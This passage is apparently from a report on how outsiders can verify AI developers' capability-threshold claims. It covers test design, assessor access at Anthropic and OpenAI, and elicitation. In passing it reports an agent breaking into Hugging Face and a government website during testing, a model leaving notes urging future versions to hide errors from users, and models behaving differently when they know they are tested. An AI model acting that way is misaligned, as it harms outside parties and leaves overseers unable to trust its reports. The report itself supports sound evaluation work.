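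The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025, is a well-known proxy test in biology. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems that come up in practical work with viruses. A question might describe a cell culture that has gone wrong and ask which of several statements about the cause are true. The test-taker must pick all the true statements and no false ones to get the mark. The questions are meant to test knowledge that people gain in the lab and can't easily look up.

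Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions each had been given. These results are from spring 2025, several model generations ago, so o3's score is best read as a minimum for what the strongest current models know.

The marking is strict, and most of the experts can go to a laboratory and try again. Their low score therefore doesn't mean that they are bad at virology, and o3's higher score doesn't make it a better virologist than they are.

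It is even weaker evidence of whether a novice with the model could carry out an attack. The people who wrote the questions had already picked out the details that mattered, whereas a beginner looking at a failed culture may describe the wrong ones. The test requires the model to recognise true statements, but a novice would also have to carry out its advice, which takes steady hands, clean equipment and weeks of repeated work. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Help with laboratory troubleshooting is most relevant to magnification, which means growing the agent, and much less relevant to acquiring or releasing it.

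The Virology Capabilities Test is still relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's examples for the level that matches High include information that would be difficult for a non-specialist to find and that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". The test comes close to measuring whether a model can provide such information, but it doesn't include the person being helped.

OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. For example, if an attack requires troubleshooting, a model without that skill can't supply that part, while a model with it removes one obstacle and others may remain. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the skill is necessary and the testers got the model's best performance. Once models outscore experts, a developer can no longer use the test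 to argue that its model is below the threshold, and the next generation's higher score adds little information.

### When a developer treats a threshold as reached

When tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, developers often make a precautionary designation, treating the threshold as reached. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse before deciding whether the model needed them. OpenAI says it has done the same "even in the absence of direct evidence" that a model had crossed a threshold.

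OpenAI took the precaution with Astra before it made the finding. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its statement that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, on August 7, 25 days before the designation.

A verifier could refute the September statement by showing that the exploits didn't run or that a person had written the hard parts. To refute the August statement, the verifier would have to show that the tests did rule out the Critical level, which hardly anyone has a reason to try.

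The protections that the developer applies as a result are then the part worth checking. OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted model weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. On August 18, OpenAI added details that an outsider could test. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. A verifier with permission could stage a fake breach and time the response, a test that is easier to fail than anything in the definition of Critical.

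Precaution seems the right response to an uncertain result, and it spares the public a long argument over whether help is "meaningful". But it also makes the threshold less informative. OpenAI has said it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. If every model is treated as High, the label won't show outsiders which one first had the capability. The developer also has less reason to pay for the expensive studies that would find out, since the answer wouldn't change what it does.

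### Thresholds on the pace of research

Some thresholds concern the pace of the developer's own progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a sustained doubling of that pace, with the company completing two years' worth of advances in one. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a comparable measure, which is met when a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months.

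Both depend on a ratio between two figures that outsiders can't see, although having a number makes them sound more exact than "significant help". The verifier needs the company's earlier pace, its present pace, and an estimate of how much of the difference is due to AI, because a laboratory that hires twice as many researchers and buys three times as many chips will also move faster.

Speed at individual tasks can mislead too. Suppose writing code takes 60 percent of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments to run takes the other 40 percent. If AI makes coding five times faster, the coding takes 12 percent of the original project time, and the whole project takes 52 percent. The project is then about 1.9 times faster, just short of a doubling. The same arithmetic applies to any work with a bottleneck. Staff at such a company could truthfully say that AI had made them five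 times as productive at coding while the company stayed below its threshold.

An outsider can't learn much more from release dates. OpenAI has said that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, so the gap between releases may now reflect caution as much as the speed of research. A verifier would need experiment logs, records of computing use and the internal scores of unreleased models, over a period long enough to show that the change had lasted. Even then, it would have to estimate how fast the same staff would have worked without AI, because no company runs that experiment.

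### The proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold that would start from a measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for proof of safeguards before developers pass successive thresholds. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations.

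Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero on the logarithmic scale. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. At 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics,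 the figure is about 47 percent.

The number is useful to a verifier because anyone with the model and the test text can compute it, without convening a panel of experts or arguing over what "many" means. Developers could also agree on a limit before training a model, and the trained model would then fall on one side of it or the other.

Pachocki himself concedes that comparing laboratories is difficult, Mint's *Explained* reports. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. They also cut text into tokens differently, which changes the score by itself. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting the loss per byte instead,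 which would be the same for both.

Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible under favourable conditions. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the test set, which Suleyman called a special case.

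Perplexity also misses some gains in capability. It describes the base model, which comes from the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Later training and step-by-step reasoning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own graph, despite nearly three years of progress between them.

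Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He scored open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that carried over to the leading laboratories, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

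Third parties can't verify OpenAI's values, which come from the company's internal code, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom. Microsoft's result doesn't change this, because Microsoft measured its own model. An outside verifier would need OpenAI's base models, the test text, and some assurance that the text was not in the training data. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says he has no inside information, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains that company's equivalent scores. If he is right, a verifier has already seen such scores under an agreement that keeps them confidential.

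The link to harm seems weakest. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He hasn't proposed a first limit. Perplexity can't replace a threshold defined by a specific danger, but developers might use it as a signal to stop and run other tests, which is close to what Altman and Brockman suggest.

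### Comparing verdicts between developers

Two companies can both truthfully say that a model is below the threshold and mean different things. OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic technical training and known kinds of weapon, but CB-1 also requires help with using the weapon and serious potential for catastrophe. A model that helped a novice make a small amount of a known toxin could therefore count as High without reaching CB-1. The thresholds for research pace also differ. Anthropic's is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, so a company whose pace had tripled would have passed Anthropic's threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's.

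Two companies may publish the same label even if one has demonstrated that its model has the capability and the other just can't rule it out. A more cautious company will publish the label sooner, so ranking models by their labels could make a careful developer's model look more dangerous.

Test results are much easier to compare than the verdicts based on them. If a verifier reported that a model, with stated tools and no human help, had built working exploits for six of ten listed systems, readers could check that result against any developer's definition. They could also compare it with another model's result if the systems and conditions were the same. The verifier would still have to apply each company's wording separately to reach a verdict.

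OpenAI has a practical interest in such comparisons because it allows itself to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. The other developer's label wouldn't be enough to confirm this, because High and Critical are OpenAI's own levels.

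## What the verifier must be allowed to see and touch

To confirm that a model built working exploits for six of ten listed systems, a verifier needs the model, the tools it used and a log of every attempt. An ordinary customer gets only the model, with filters applied. Most third-party assessments still rely on public products and information, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers who offer more usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. A verifier with too little access may be unable to answer a question, or may give a confident but wrong answer.

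### The product on sale and the model behind it

Anyone with an account can test the safeguards of a public product without the developer's cooperation. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of it, that casts doubt on the claim that the safeguards are sufficient. But the tester may have broken the terms of use. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research, on condition that auditors follow established practice.

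A product with filters and refusal training is poor evidence of what the underlying model can do. If it refuses a hundred questions about pathogens, the tester has measured those safeguards and can't conclude that the model is unable to answer.

The public product may also lag well behind the models a developer uses in-house. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the unreleased models show a clear acceleration. A verifier who sees only the public models could therefore have accurate data and still wrongly conclude that the company has not crossed a threshold on the pace of research.

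Access before release helps the verifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that since the launch of GPT-4, the company has let some outsiders test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. But outsiders have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint just before release could not have caught the incident. Developers also use models internally long before they sell them. A verifier who sees only the final version and finds it safe to sell may wrongly infer that developing it was safe too.

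With a helpful-only version of the model, the verifier can test what the model could do if it never refused. Open refusals are easy to spot in a test, but in a partial refusal the model may only give a vague answer or leave out a step. A grader who can't compare that answer with the helpful-only version's will mistake the refusal for a lack of capability.

### Reasoning traces, retraining and model internals

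Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can help explain a score. Suppose a model fails most of a hacking test. Its trace might show that it noticed the exercise was artificial and stopped trying, in which case a verifier with only the score would wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. The verifier could also overestimate a model that passed because it found the answers in a file left on the test machine.

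For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. Chains of thought are useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A verifier who can fine-tune the model can test whether a malicious user could train away its refusals or add a missing skill. Without this access, the verifier might declare a downloadable model below a threshold when a modest amount of extra training would push it above. This was the concern in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. The concern is less pressing for a model that stays on the developer's computers, unless someone steals a copy.

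Research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes. A verifier who sees only good behaviour in tests may therefore wrongly expect the same behaviour in use. With access to a model's internals, researchers can examine the numerical activity inside it as it runs, and may find signs that it has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. The methods for reading internals are still immature, so for now they can raise suspicions more easily than they can confirm or dismiss them.

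### Logs, records and staff

With test logs, a verifier can check how a developer got its result. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 of 50 tasks, below its warning level of 15. The logs might show that the test software crashed in 20 of the runs before the model could start. The model would then have solved 10 of the 30 tasks it attempted, and at that rate it would have solved about 17 of the 50. A verifier who relied on the reported score would have wrongly confirmed that the model was below the warning level. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

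A verifier needs training records to check whether the test questions were in the training data, since otherwise it may mistake memorised answers for skill. The records can also show when a behaviour began. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started, during its training, to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of tracing when this started. For thresholds on research pace, a verifier also needs records of computing use, or it may credit AI with progress that came from extra chips.

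By interviewing staff, a verifier can learn things nobody wrote down. A company's procedure may require two people to approve each test report, while everyone on the team knows that the second person signs without reading. A verifier who saw only the documents would conclude that the company double-checks its results. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues for interviews: "They tell you what you're missing." The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR proposed that these interviews be private, presumably because people are less frank in front of a manager.

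### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two verifiers can reach the same verdict from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a verdict deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous verification that a dishonest developer couldn't defeat.

| Level | Access | Method | Readiness in January 2026 |
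|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about one system | Relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | Relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Takes few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
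| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit can catch honest mistakes in the material the company hands over, such as a badly designed test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. An AAL-2 auditor sees enough of the company to notice mistakes outside that material. The auditor might discover that the safety team tested an old version, or that staff had been using the model internally for months before anyone assessed it.

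At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor depends on the company for much of its evidence, and a company that wants to deceive can choose what to provide, as the breast implant maker PIP did. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to test the company's account against evidence the company can't easily arrange. For an AI model, that might mean comparing the training records with separate measurements of what the chips were doing. AAL-3 makes deception harder, but only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out significant deception.

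Neither is possible yet. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the missing technology, and they want the leading companies to take part in early trials. Until both are possible, a verdict on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold rests partly on the assumption that the developer is honest.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by six companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially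 sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions.

METR's team at Anthropic are embedded assessors, verifiers who work inside the developer with access to some or all of its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

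Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and far more access. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest, and Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after its current review.

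These terms are a large change from the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under an agreement made before the October announcement, was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. But readers of a favourable review under such terms can't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked. Anthropic has now given up that veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

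The change took some negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Six researchers may be too few to make full use of the employee-level access Anthropic has offered. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

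Even generous access has limited value if verifiers don't have time to read the material. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers.

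### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Each has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs of subversion in OpenAI's models. Subversion means attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) or the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

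Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The plan also includes a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

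Goodfire, which specialises in model internals, differs in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check the company's claims.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are known in most detail.

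| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can use | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
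| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo learns from staff | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |

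Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company a say over evidence it may find embarrassing.

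Transluce can study an unreleased model but can't tell the public anything about it. On these terms, a verifier couldn't announce that such a model had crossed a threshold. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce will publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps in its access.

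Both companies' evaluators also have to consider when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are made public. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. If the finding is that a model has crossed a threshold, there may be nothing to fix, and a delay would only keep the information from customers and governments.

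### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a commitment by Anthropic. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern might reasonably keep quiet.

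Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

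OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Mowshowitz, who also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable partners and useful questions when nobody was forcing it to.

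The critics are right on the narrow question of the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it is starting small but doesn't dispute this. It is still unclear whether the pilots will lead to something better. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

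Apollo's experience since then is less encouraging. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", whereas Apollo had announced a study of training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, the most useful part of Apollo's report could be its account of what it wasn't allowed to see.

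### Which assessments concern a capability threshold

OpenAI's four agreements cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This work helps assess whether a model is safe enough to use despite its capabilities. It also bears on capability claims, since a model that hides its abilities from testers would undermine them. But none of the agreements sets out to check whether a model has reached High or Critical, so the four assessments would give outsiders no new independent verdict on, for example, OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

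Two of the reviews at Anthropic come closer. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the subject of the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, in the company's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio has the least access of Anthropic's outside evaluators and needs approval to publish.

The other example concerns automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, an outside party, used non-public evidence to examine a named threshold and published a doubt that Anthropic might not have welcomed.

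METR reached that view during a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded team and started before it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that, over about 11 weeks, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

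Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, read the study as showing that Anthropic had crossed Anthropic's own "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which includes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the data are consistent with a doubling but also with a smaller increase. If METR had been able to study only public models, it would probably have had no basis for the argument.

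### Seeing more than one may publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that they depended on redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was speeding up the research would be commercially valuable and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

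A few weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra writes that companies rarely make claims about losing control of AI that anyone can cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. If experts don't yet agree on what the evidence means, a verifier's private judgment is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence, because other experts can't challenge that judgment.

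McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods that a competitor could copy, but weaker for test scores and definitions, which would let readers judge a verdict without teaching anyone how to build the model. Cotra's argument matters most for thresholds that depend on judgment. One trusted verifier can privately settle whether an exploit runs. But even METR's researchers disagreed and were uncertain about whether an acceleration is "dramatic", and readers have a legitimate interest in seeing why.

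### What access costs

Every outsider with access to a frontier model is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others had probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A nonprofit that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, and it has a much smaller security budget than they do.

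Embedding helps with this, because the secrets can stay in the developer's building. METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, and OpenAI provides the devices and workspace for Transluce. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and pass on a summary. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is a serious weakness if the developer built the AI.

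Testing can harm people outside it. A test of hacking ability requires a model to attack something, and the model may attack the wrong target. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own security evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that other admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, and that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A verifier running the same kind of test takes on the same risk. By the end of August, METR had made a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party.

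The most informative tests are the hardest to hand over. Testing a helpful-only model with hacking tools and no filters is the right way to find out what the model can do, but that version is also the most likely to cause damage if it gets out of the test environment. A developer therefore has good reason to insist on strict isolation and close monitoring before letting an outsider run it. That reason doesn't justify withholding the logs of tests the developer has already run, because logs can't carry out an attack.

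## Drawing out what the model can do

How a verifier runs a model can change the result a great deal. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can work out how to win an unfamiliar game without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep that reasoning. The model was the same both times, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

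A model's capability score depends on the harness, the tools, how many tokens and attempts the model gets, and how skilled the testers are. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity doesn't specify most of these conditions, so a verifier has to choose them and defend those choices.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much a model can do on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that METR would expect the model to complete half the time. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

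To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

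p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 80 percent on two-hour tasks and 20 percent on 32-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which for this model would be two hours.

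The curve averages over tasks on which a model's success varies widely. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a task to a score

Suppose one of the tasks is to repair a program in which each fix exposes another fault, and skilled people need six hours to do it. Before giving a model this task, METR's testers try the model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and correct failures unrelated to ability. The harness may be a simple loop such as ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The testers' skill matters most at this stage. If a model keeps sending commands in a format that the harness can't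 read, a careless tester will conclude that the model can't program.

METR then scores the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. If the testers had scored the model on the tasks they used to adjust the harness, the result would partly reflect how well the harness fit those tasks.

The result also depends on the model's tools. A model that can run the faulty program can check each repair instead of guessing from the code. The budget matters too, because METR limits the tokens and time for each run. If the model reaches the limit while working on the last fault, the run fails, even though another hour might have been enough.

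METR runs the model six independent times on each task, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. If the task is to repair a program and the model succeeds in four of the six runs, its success rate on that task is 67 percent. A tester who counted a task as solved when any run succeeded would report 100 percent from the same runs.

Finally, software scores the runs automatically, and METR looks for runs that got credit improperly. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before changing any scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because tasks and test software break and the testers have to start again.

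### The effect of tokens and attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave several recent models about ten runs each with up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Some other models had only five runs at the larger budgets, so one unusually good or bad run could noticeably change their averages.

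According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million in the institute's cyber range evaluation improved performance by up to 59 percent. If that is a relative gain, a model's average could rise from 10 steps to about 16. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the tests did not reach the limit of what the models could do.

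Longer tasks also need disproportionately more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports on the institute's study of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of its own. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. From a minute to an hour, task length increases 60-fold, but token use increases about a thousandfold. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most relevant to thresholds for complete cyberattacks or automated research.

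The institute also found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs, and very little when feedback is missing or slow. So a verifier can't assume that ten times the computing will help as much in biology as in hacking.

The number of attempts can matter nearly as much. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent. If Sol had had a 55.9 percent chance on every task at every attempt, it would have solved about 96 percent within four. It solved far fewer, so it must have been unlikely to solve many of the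 tasks however often it tried, at least in that setup.

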